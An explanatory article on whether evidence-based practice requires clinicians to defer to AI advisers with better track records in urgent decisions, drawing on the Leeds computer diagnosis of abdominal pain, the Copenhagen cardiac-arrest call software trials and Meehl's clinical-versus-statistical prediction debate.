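# Evidence-Based Practice and AI Advice in Urgent Clinical Decisions

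## What evidence-based practice asks when there is no time to examine reasons

Evidence-based practice is health care in which clinicians make decisions by combining the best available research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. A group centred on McMaster University in Canada launched it in the early 1990s as evidence-based medicine. Within a decade most medical schools were teaching its principles as core material, and the broader name came into use as nursing, physiotherapy, social work and other fields adopted the approach.

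The founders of evidence-based practice mostly had published research in mind as evidence. Clinicians now also use AI advisers, software that gives them an alert, a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation and leaves the action to them. Suppose an adviser has had better measured results than the clinician on past cases of the same kind, and the delay needed to examine reasons would harm the patient. Evidence-based practice then seems to require the clinician to follow the adviser, even against their own judgement. Whether it does depends on what the founders counted as evidence and how much they thought evidence could settle.

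### The founding statements

Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2017), in *Progress in evidence-based medicine*, date the term "evidence-based medicine" to 1991, when Guyatt introduced it. A year later, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group set out the idea more fully in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, an article in the medical journal JAMA. It opens with a junior doctor who admits a 43-year-old man after his first seizure, which has left him worried about having another. In what the group calls the way of the past, a senior colleague tells her that the risk is high but cannot put a number on it, and she passes this on to the patient. In the way of the future, she spends half an hour and $2.68 going to the library, searching a database, picking the one relevant article out of 25, and checking that its methods are sound and its results apply to her patient. She can then tell him that the risk of another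 seizure is 43 to 51 per cent within one year and 51 to 60 per cent within three, and that it will probably drop below 20 per cent if he goes 18 months without one.

The group gave authority much less weight than earlier practice had, because it believed that physicians could learn to assess evidence for themselves and so judge how far to trust an expert. An opaque AI adviser, whose user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, does not fit neatly into this contrast between authority and evidence. It gives a verdict without reasons, as the senior colleague did, but it can come with measured results, which the colleague's opinion lacked. The story also depends on the physician having half an hour to spare. The patient had already received an anticonvulsant and his brain scan was normal, so the decision could wait. The working group admitted that a clinician with a pressing problem might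 not have time to review the evidence, and it looked to better summaries and to computers for a remedy.

The definition that most later writers use comes from Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*. They described the practice as "integrating individual clinical expertise with the best available external clinical evidence", and added the patient's choice as a third part. The three parts do different jobs:

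- Research evidence covers the accuracy of tests, the likely course of a disease, and the benefits and harms of treatments. It need not come from a randomised trial. To learn how accurate a diagnostic test is, Sackett and colleagues wrote, one needs a study of patients whom clinicians suspect of having the disorder.
- Clinical expertise is the proficiency that comes from practice. It includes skill in diagnosis, and it also decides whether the research applies to the individual patient at all.
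- The patient's values determine how much each possible benefit or harm should count.

By this standard, a good validation study of an AI adviser, which tests the software on patients whose records were not used to build it, is ordinary research evidence. But Sackett and colleagues also held that neither evidence nor expertise is enough alone. They warned that practice without expertise risks becoming "tyrannised by evidence", because even excellent evidence may not apply to a particular patient.

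*Evidence-Based Practice Is Not Synonymous With Delivery of Uniform Health Care* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2014) rejects the view, common among health administrators, that evidence-based practice requires the same care for everyone. The Incidental Economist's commentary on the essay, *Evidence-based medicine does not mean everyone is treated the same*, reports two reasons. Patients in the same medical situation want different things, so good decisions will differ between them, and too few guidelines are trustworthy enough to justify standard care. The 2017 review by Djulbegovic and Guyatt relates this to a widely used grading system in which a strong recommendation is right for all or almost all patients. A weak recommendation is right for most, and the clinician should explain the evidence so that the patient can share in the decision.

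The 1992 programme's expectation that clinicians would appraise research themselves did not survive. Sackett and colleagues already noted that a general physician would have to examine 19 articles a day to keep up, while British consultants reported reading for less than an hour a week. Djulbegovic and Guyatt recount that, after ten years of teaching, the movement concluded that few clinicians would ever have the skill to appraise research in depth and that those who did would seldom have the time. It turned to summaries and guidelines that specialists had appraised beforehand. Barton (2001), in *Having the evidence in your hand is just a start*, reported that 72 per cent of British general practitioners often used such summaries, which they could reach in seconds. Tikkinen and Guyatt (2021), in *Understanding of research results, evidence summaries and their applicability*, argued that medical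 students need to understand summaries and judge where they apply more than they need to criticise original studies.

For two decades, evidence-based practice has recommended that clinicians rely on evidence that somebody else has examined. A clinician who uses AI advice therefore does not breach it merely by not checking the reasons personally. The clinician still has to judge whether the evidence fits the patient and what the patient would want.

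### The argument for following the better record

The case for letting the machine decide runs in four steps, each open to an objection.

1. *A clinician ought to act on the best available evidence about this patient.* Research evidence is only one of the three parts of evidence-based practice, so a duty to act on it alone would leave out clinical expertise and the patient's values.
2. *An adviser's track record is such evidence.* A record describes a group of past patients, and this patient may differ from that group in ways that change how likely the adviser is to be right.
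3. *In the time available nobody can examine the adviser's reasons.* Urgent decisions vary a great deal in how much time they allow, and a clinician who cannot examine reasons may still be able to check other things.
4. *So the better record should decide.* A good record at establishing what is wrong with patients does not by itself show what anyone ought to do for them.

On a strong reading, the fourth step calls for deference, which means acting on the adviser's output instead of one's own contrary judgement. On a weak reading, it establishes only a normative pull, meaning that the better evidence behind the recommendation is a reason to follow it, but other reasons may outweigh that one. A clinician can accept the weak reading and still override the adviser by acting on their own judgement against its output.

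Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives grounds for stopping at the weak reading. He allows that clinicians seem justified in using the output of a well-validated system as a premise in their reasoning, and perhaps even obliged to. But a decision about treatment also needs premises about value. His example is a patient called Hannah, who might find one treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about, or might rule another out on religious grounds. No statistic about outcomes contains that information, however accurate the system that produced it. (Holm also doubts that validation is enough without an explanation of the output, a separate dispute.)

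This objection is weaker the more urgent and one-sided the case is. If nearly every patient would want the treatment once the diagnosis was certain, Hannah's particular values are unlikely to change the answer, and the clinician and the machine disagree about facts. In such cases, the argument for deference depends on the second and third steps.

*Towards evidence-based practice 2.0* (2024), a review of what AI could add to each of the three parts, describes the general difficulty with step 2. Research often studies groups that are more alike than the patients seen in routine care, and a conclusion that holds for a population may not hold for every member of it. The clinician may also know something that is missing from the software's data. For example, software that reads vital signs from the hospital record may register a fast heartbeat but have no entry showing that the patient inhaled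 salbutamol, which speeds the heart, ten minutes earlier. Psychologists and physicians have argued since the 1950s about how often such knowledge improves on a statistical prediction, and clinicians can be wrong about which facts make a patient an exception.

### Reading a track record

The phrase "better record" hides several numbers. Three of them recur in almost every study of AI advice:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the adviser flags.
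- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the adviser leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

The figures below are invented. They describe 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous condition, and compare an adviser with a clinician who sees the same patients without its help.

| Invented example | Condition present | Condition absent | All |
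|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Adviser does not flag the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Clinician suspects the condition | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Clinician does not suspect it | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The adviser's sensitivity is 90 per cent (90 out of 100) and its specificity is 80 per cent (720 out of 900). Its positive predictive value is 33 per cent (90 out of 270), so two in three of its alerts are false. The clinician has a sensitivity of 70 per cent, a specificity of 95 per cent and a positive predictive value of 61 per cent.

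Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same adviser, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would flag 18 of those 20 and 196 of the 980 without it. Its positive predictive value would fall to about 8 per cent. This is one reason for external validation, which tests a system at sites other than the one where its developers built it.

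The adviser finds 20 more sick patients than the clinician but raises 135 more false alarms, so its record is better only if missing a case does more harm than about seven false alarms. That is clearly true for a fatal condition with a harmless treatment, but much less obvious for a condition whose treatment can itself kill. In both cases someone has to weigh the harms before calling one record better, so values enter the argument before step 4.

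Deference also concerns the cases where clinician and adviser disagree, and overall figures can mislead about those. The table does not give the exact number of patients whom the adviser flags and the clinician does not suspect, but it implies that they include between 20 and 30 sick patients and between 135 and 180 healthy ones. The adviser is therefore right in between 10 and 18 per cent of these disagreements, well below its overall 33 per cent. Following it may still be the better policy if missing a case is harmful enough. But a clinician who thinks this adviser is usually right when they disagree would be wrong, and a study that reports only sensitivity and specificity would not correct the mistake.

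How researchers arrived at the figures also matters. According to the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, a study of a diagnostic test should include patients with mild and severe cases, and people with other disorders that doctors commonly confuse with the one in question. It should also compare the test, independently and blind, with the best available method of establishing the diagnosis. The group also observed that a local expert in a technique such as ultrasound may do far better than the published average. Studies of AI advisers often report how clinicians performed as a group, but the argument for deference depends on how the machine compares with the one clinician at the bedside, who will usually have no measured record.

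### Seconds, minutes and hours

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has in effect taken a position on step 3. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. According to the training organisation CITI Program, FDA's guidance on that exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails this condition because clinicians lack the time for such a review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the description could fit many health care settings.

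The omission matters because "no time" covers different situations. A call-taker on an emergency line has seconds to decide whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. That is enough time to notice an alert, perhaps ask the caller one more question, and act, but not to look at the software's inputs, let alone its reasons. Any checking must happen months earlier, when the service tests the system on its own calls and decides what staff should do when an alert appears. The call-taker then follows a policy that others have examined, much as a doctor follows a good guideline.

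A doctor who has a few minutes to read the heart tracing of a patient with chest pain can look at the same tracing that the software analysed, confirm that it belongs to the right patient, repeat it if an electrode has slipped, and ask a colleague. The doctor can also open one of the prepared summaries that Barton described. These checks test whether the software's track record applies to this patient, a judgement that Sackett and colleagues reserved for clinical expertise, but they do not reveal why the software reached its result.

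A clinician who has hours to decide can gather new evidence. A team that suspects a worsening infection on a ward can repeat blood tests, watch how the patient responds, call a specialist and talk with the family. There would even be time for the half-hour library search of 1992. But extra time does not make an opaque system less opaque. Shortage of time and opacity are separate obstacles that often occur together, and step 3 conflates them. Where opacity is the obstacle, waiting is worthwhile only if independent evidence about the patient could change the decision.

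Time pressure affects the clinician's own judgement too. *Towards evidence-based practice 2.0* cites research in which hurry, frequent task-switching and decisions on limited information made clinicians' cognitive biases worse. A doctor who performs as well as the software in a study may do worse than it under time pressure, which strengthens the case for deference. But time pressure can also undermine a quick check of the software, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias.

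### Alerts, diagnoses and treatment recommendations

Deference involves different things for different kinds of advice. An alert signals that a patient may need attention. Following it means going to look at the patient, which takes a few minutes and leaves every later choice open. The main danger is the number of alerts, since 180 false alarms among 1,000 patients take time away from other patients. Many alerts start as a risk estimate between 0 and 100 per cent and sound when it passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the choice of threshold already reflects a judgement about how bad a missed case is.

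A diagnosis is a claim about what is wrong with the patient. Later tests can often show whether it was correct, so sensitivity and specificity are good measures of diagnostic accuracy. A track record is most directly relevant when the disagreement is about a diagnosis, provided the patients are comparable.

Treatment recommendations are harder to score. Each one combines a judgement about the patient's condition, a prediction of what each option would do, and a weighting of the possible results. Agreement with what doctors did in the past shows only that the software resembles those doctors. If patients did better when their doctors happened to do what it recommends, they may have been less sick to begin with. Sackett and colleagues warned that non-experimental studies routinely lead people to conclude falsely that a treatment works. They preferred randomised trials but accepted that some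 questions cannot wait for one. The software may therefore have an excellent record at diagnosis and almost no record at choosing treatment, even when it displays both on the same screen.

The patient's values also matter most in decisions about treatment. Evidence-based practice normally takes them into account through shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient discuss the evidence and the patient's values and choose together. An unconscious patient cannot take part, and a frightened patient with minutes to decide can do so only to a limited extent. The clinician then has to rely on what the patient said earlier, what relatives report, or what most people in that position would want. An AI adviser trained on outcomes such as survival may have none of this information, and a patient's written refusal of resuscitation stands whatever the software recommends.

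## The Leeds computer diagnosis of acute abdominal pain

Around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain from the patient's history and a physical examination. Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, describes it as one of the first decision-support systems in practical use and the first that anyone evaluated thoroughly. In its first trial, the program diagnosed patients more accurately than the senior surgeons working alongside it. Over the next twenty years, researchers tested it in other hospitals, with mixed results.

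Doctors usually have hours to decide whether to operate on a patient with acute abdominal pain. About half of hospital patients with such pain have non-specific pain, meaning that nobody finds a cause and the pain normally goes away. Roughly a quarter have appendicitis, and their appendix may burst if the surgeon waits too long. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, put the death rate at 1.7 per cent among patients with a perforated appendix and 0.3 per cent among those without one. Operating on everybody would expose many patients who don't need surgery to wound infections and other complications. Operations that found nothing in need of surgery, called negative laparotomies, were common.

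### The calculation

A doctor recorded the findings on a printed form, and an assistant entered them at a terminal on the ward. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes the terminal's link to an English Electric KDF9, a large university computer, which returned a probability for each possible diagnosis. The seven possible diagnoses included non-specific pain. According to Hasman, the Leeds group had first checked whether different clinicians recorded the same finding in the same way, and left out the items on which they often differed.

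The program used Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability using new evidence. The rule requires data on how common each diagnosis is among such patients before examination (the prior probability), and how often patients with each diagnosis show each finding. For every diagnosis, the program multiplied the prior by the frequencies of all the patient's findings. It then divided each product by the sum of the products, so that the results added up to 100 per cent.

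The numbers below are invented, and they cover only three diagnoses and three findings.

| Invented example | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Inflamed gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Frequency of pain in the lower right abdomen | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Frequency of guarding (muscles tense when pressed) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Frequency of lost appetite | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
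| Product of the four numbers | 0.1344 | 0.0180 | 0.0014 |
| Probability given the findings | 87% | 12% | 1% |

Before the examination, non-specific pain was twice as likely as appendicitis. But the three findings occur together in 45 per cent of patients with appendicitis (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80) and only 3 per cent of those with non-specific pain, so appendicitis becomes the more likely diagnosis. Multiplying the initial probability of each diagnosis by the probability of the findings gives 0.1344 for appendicitis and a total of 0.1538, so the probability of appendicitis is now 87 per cent.

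Multiplying the frequencies is correct only if the findings are independent within each diagnosis. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those with guarding must be just as likely as the rest to have lost their appetite. Real symptoms are often not independent. Suppose the doctor adds a fourth finding, pain when the pressing hand lets go, with the same frequencies as guarding. The program would raise the probability of appendicitis from 87 to 96 per cent. But if the new sign always appears together with guarding, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 87 per cent. Such double counting usually makes the probabilities too extreme, though the most likely diagnosis often stays the same.

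The assumption was necessary in practice because thirty yes-or-no findings can combine in over a billion ways, and no hospital could collect enough patients to count each combination. The Leeds group had records of 600 patients. It also tried replacing those records with clinicians' estimates, and Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) describe the test in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*. They ran the program twice on 472 patients, once with frequencies from the 600 records and once with frequencies estimated by six clinicians. Hasman notes that the program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates.

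Anyone with the table of frequencies could repeat the program's arithmetic, so it was not opaque in the way many later systems are. The Leeds case therefore tests how far a good track record can justify deferring to a program when opacity is not an obstacle.

### The comparison with senior surgeons

From January to December 1971, de Dombal's group followed 304 emergency patients on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. A computer program diagnosed each patient from the findings of the registrar, a surgeon in training, at the first examination. The surgical team did not see its output. In most cases the final diagnosis came from an operation. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 patients, or 91.8 per cent. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6 per cent. Registrars were right 77 per cent of the time, and house surgeons,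 the most junior doctors on the unit, 72 per cent.

The errors on appendicitis mattered most to patients. The program correctly classified 84 of the 85 cases and misclassified six patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis. The senior clinicians correctly diagnosed 75 cases and misdiagnosed 27 patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis. Six patients whose appendicitis they first diagnosed as non-specific pain waited more than eight hours for surgery. On these figures, following the program would have reduced the harm from both missed cases and false alarms, so there was no need to weigh one against the other.

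The program was wrong in 25 cases and the senior clinician in 62, so when exactly one of them was right, it was the program at least 71 per cent of the time. A surgeon on that unit who knew these results would have had a strong reason to take the program's diagnosis seriously when it differed from their own.

The Leeds group compared the program to a stethoscope, whose findings a doctor may disregard when they conflict with the other evidence. It expected doctors to go back for more information when the program's output surprised them, which they usually had time to do.

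### Results at other hospitals

A much larger study followed in the 1980s. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared 4,075 patients seen before the program arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards, at eight centres with more than 250 doctors. Care improved on nearly every measure:

| Adams and colleagues | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
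| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated at surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Negative laparotomies per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same years, although the two groups of patients were similar in age, sex and diagnosis. Part of the improvement in the accuracy of first diagnoses came from doctors offering a diagnosis more often. Offering none counted as an error, and the proportion of cases in which this happened fell from 14 per cent to 2 per cent.

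The program's own accuracy was far below the Leeds figure. It was right in 68.2 per cent of the 5,739 cases where its output could be checked, or slightly over 70 per cent once Adams and colleagues added the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. The surgical teams reached 74.2 per cent after investigation. The comparison is rough, since the teams had test results that the program lacked, but it gives a surgeon who has finished investigating no reason to defer to the program. Adams and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to more junior doctors collecting the findings.

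In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) reported worse results from three Scottish hospitals. Across 6,962 cases, the program was right in 48 to 59 per cent, an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent, and the clinicians in 65 per cent. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

The review by Liu and colleagues suggests that this was a general pattern. They compared studies of many decision tools for abdominal pain using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in a single number. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool at the site where it had been developed than when they tested it elsewhere, and three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool than when others did. In the 1971 comparison, the developers evaluated their own tool at the site where they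 had developed it.

Liu and colleagues pooled 13 direct comparisons and found that the tools produced 38 per cent fewer false alarms than unaided doctors. The tools may also have missed more cases. The estimate was 34 per cent more, but the margin of error included no difference. Liu and colleagues concluded that such tools could help to confirm appendicitis but not to rule it out. In Leeds, 136 of the 137 patients whom the program classed as having non-specific pain did have it. A surgeon elsewhere who relied on that figure to send patients home would have been taking an unknown risk.

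Hasman gives two reasons why the program performed worse at other hospitals. First, local doctors refer patients differently, so hospitals receive different mixes of patients and the priors differ. If appendicitis in the invented example had a prior of 10 per cent, non-specific pain 85 per cent and gallbladder disease 5 per cent, the same three findings would make appendicitis 63 per cent likely instead of 87 per cent. Second, clinicians in different places understood the terms on the form differently. One surgeon might record guarding where another would record mild tenderness, and the frequencies from Leeds would then describe a different sign. Hasman warns that the program could become dangerous in such conditions, and that clinicians at a new site needed training before they used it.

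### Forms, feedback and the controlled trial

If the program was often no more accurate than the doctors, something else must explain why care improved. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks gave an early clue in a further report on the Leeds trial in 1974. The share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) reported that clinicians' unaided diagnostic accuracy also improved, from 73 to 84 per cent over five months with the system, and declined when the feedback stopped.

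The form made doctors ask every question and record every answer, and the feedback told them how often they had been right. Adams and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving different groups of doctors different parts of the package. With forms alone, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. With forms and the computer it reached 64.8 per cent, so the forms accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained. Sutton (1989), reviewing the field in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, credited much of the benefit to forms and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those two.

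In 1992, Wellwood and colleagues published a controlled trial of 5,193 patients in which doctors were randomly assigned to work without support or with one of three kinds of support. Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to 2003 and found no other trial of the effect on care that met their standards. Doctors without support admitted 42.8 per cent of their patients to hospital, compared with 34.2 to 38.5 per cent in the supported groups. There was no clear difference in perforated appendices or negative laparotomies, which had both improved greatly in the before-and-after study. Sensitivity was 28 per cent without support and 42 to 48 per cent with it, but this large difference was not statistically significant, so it remains uncertain whether support improved diagnosis. Wellwood and colleagues recommended structured sheets for junior doctors and an early commitment to a diagnosis,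 and thought that better computer support might bring further benefit.

A study showing that doctors do better work with an AI adviser may justify a hospital in installing it, even if an individual doctor has no reason to follow its output over their own judgement. Adams and colleagues measured improvement among doctors who used the Leeds program as they saw fit, and did not test what would happen if doctors deferred to it.

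### Why the program did not become routine

Time was one obstacle. Hasman reports that a clinician needed five minutes to get a result from the desktop version, which adds up to 75 to 100 minutes a day for 15 to 20 patients. When Adams and colleagues polled users after their trial, 30 per cent complained that the system took too long when they were busy, although nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

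Routine use of the Leeds system also depended on local support. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system on trial in 1987. After twelve months, only two still used it routinely. Interviews suggested that this was because consultants did not back the system, junior doctors disliked it and there were too few clerical staff to run it.

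The program covered only one clinical problem, and attempts to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed. Much of its benefit was also available more cheaply from a paper checklist, which Liu and colleagues estimated would probably be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer, under their stated assumptions.

Doctors may also have felt little need for advice, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis is unlikely to spend five minutes checking it. Hasman describes a study of another system, for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90 per cent confident in their diagnoses but correct in fewer than 60 per cent of them.

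### Statistical and clinical prediction

The Leeds trials belong to a wider dispute about how best to combine information about a person once somebody has collected it. The American psychologist Paul Meehl opened this dispute in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal human judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Either method can use a clinician's observations. In Leeds, the findings came from the registrar's examination, and the disagreement was about how to combine them.

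Meehl concluded in 1954 that the evidence strongly favoured statistical methods, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the same case in *Science* in 1989, drawing on nearly 100 comparisons. They argued that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, while people tire, weigh information differently from one case to the next, and seldom learn how their predictions turned out. The Leeds experience with feedback fits that last point well.

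The best-known summary of the evidence, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a tally in which no more than 5 per cent of these studies favoured the clinician, so the two did roughly equally well in about half. A later synthesis of 67 studies in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

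This literature gives clinicians good reason to doubt that experience alone will outperform a formula built on similar patients, though it does not show that a particular formula will do better in a particular hospital. The Scottish results are a clear exception to the average, because clinicians there outperformed a program that had outperformed senior surgeons in Leeds. A hospital can find out whether it is also an exception only through external validation on its own patients.

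### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The injury is certain, the equation does not account for it, and its effect on the prediction is obvious. Writers on prediction now call any such fact a "broken leg".

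People too often think they have found a broken leg, an exceptional fact that justifies overriding the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians may override a formula freely, their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. One of their examples was a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A statistical rule was right in 83 per cent of new cases. Experienced clinicians with the same data were right in 58 per cent, and in 75 per cent when they also saw the rule's answer, so they would have done better to accept that answer every time.

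Defenders of clinical judgement reply that emergencies produce more real exceptions than psychological tests do. A standard form covers the common questions, but a patient in an emergency department may have almost anything. Sutton complained that the Leeds program lacked common sense. If its form had no entry for earlier operations, it could give a high probability of appendicitis to a patient whose appendix had been removed years before. This would be a broken leg in Meehl's sense, and a doctor could detect it by looking at the scar.

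The 1971 trial is a small test of this reply. Eight of the 304 patients, about one in 38, had conditions outside the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen, so it could not have diagnosed them correctly. The senior clinicians correctly diagnosed only one of these eight exceptions, so the existence of exceptions does not mean that clinicians can identify them. They may still have recognised that some of the others needed surgery without knowing why, which could be enough to save a patient.

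Many proposed exceptions are also less clear than a missing appendix. Steroid drugs can mask the tenderness that appendicitis normally causes, so a surgeon might reasonably distrust a low probability of appendicitis in a patient who takes them. But the surgeon must then judge how far to shift the estimate, and people tend to overcorrect when they do this. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode formulas more sparingly might come to outperform the formulas, but noted that nobody had yet tested this properly.

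## Software that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls in Copenhagen

In September 2018, the emergency medical service in Copenhagen began a randomised trial of software that analyses live emergency calls and alerts the call-taker when a patient's heart may have stopped. On recorded calls, the software had found more cardiac arrests than the call-takers had. Like the surgeons in Leeds, the call-takers were free to ignore the advice. But they had seconds to decide, while the surgeons had hours, and they could not tell how the software reached its result.

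A patient in cardiac arrest has no circulation and will die within minutes without help. Until an ambulance arrives, somebody nearby can keep some blood moving with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard and fast on the chest. Most callers need instructions, and the dispatcher who takes the call has to recognise the arrest before giving them. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, cite an estimate that dispatchers recognise 79 per cent of arrests, with a range from 46 to 98 per cent. The most commonly reported obstacle is agonal breathing, a gasping that can continue after the heart has stopped. Callers may describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and both they and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing.

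### From speech to alert

The Danish company Corti built the software from several machine learning models. One transcribes the call, and another, the classifier, uses the transcript to estimate how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Corti trained the classifier on recordings of past calls, each labelled with whether there had been an arrest. During a live call, the classifier updates its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, a prominent alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

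In an invented call, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest might be 2 per cent when a woman reports that her husband has fallen, 15 per cent when she adds that he does not answer her, and above the threshold when she mentions an odd snoring sound. The dispatcher would see only the alert and could not tell whether it came from the snoring or from a word that the software transcribed wrongly. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the system as her example of a medical tool that gives no explanation. She also notes that the software had difficulty with callers who had an accent, used a dialect or did not speak Danish.

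### The record on past calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the software on recordings of 108,607 calls that the Copenhagen centre took in 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests confirmed in a national registry. The software had a sensitivity of 84.1 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers. Its specificity was lower, at 97.3 per cent compared with 98.8 per cent. Only 21 per cent of its alerts were correct, while the dispatchers were right in 33 per cent of the calls where they suspected an arrest.

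Of the 918 arrests, the software and the dispatchers both recognised 655 and both missed 136. The software alone recognised 117, and the dispatchers alone recognised 10. So when only one of them recognised an arrest, it was the software 92 per cent of the time. These figures cover only calls in which somebody was in arrest, which a dispatcher cannot know during the call, so the case for deferring to the software is weaker than it looks from the figures alone.

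Blomberg and colleagues suggested using the software's alerts to prompt dispatchers to ask about breathing and consciousness, but concluded that the software should not send ambulances by itself. They noted that it had classified each call at the end of the recording, when it is too late to help the caller, and recommended a randomised trial.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran until the end of 2019. The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but its overloaded servers often went down, so the software processed only 169,049. It flagged 5,847 of these as suspected arrests. A random number generator assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group (2,581 calls), while the system recorded the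 alert but did not display it in the other (2,661). The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job. They were told to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately if they accepted an alert, but they could also ignore it.

The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls, most of them false alerts in which the registry showed no cardiac arrest. They also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, calls forwarded from other services, arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, and calls in which CPR had begun before anyone rang. That left 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the software had flagged.

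| Blomberg and colleagues (2021) | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 | |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min | 0.82 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. (The paper's own table gives 93.7 per cent for recognition with alerts, while its text gives 93.1 per cent, which is what 296 out of 318 comes to. The conclusion is the same either way.)

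The alerts had little room to improve recognition. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests analysed, compared with 72.4 per cent in the 2014 recordings. One reason is that the trial enrolled only arrests that the software had flagged, and these tend to be easier for people to recognise too. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had recognised 85 per cent of the arrests that the software also recognised. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

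The recognition result is therefore less conclusive than it looks. A standard calculation shows that the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about two percentage points in the recognition rate to a rise of about seven, and a rise of seven would be most of the improvement possible. The timings are stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

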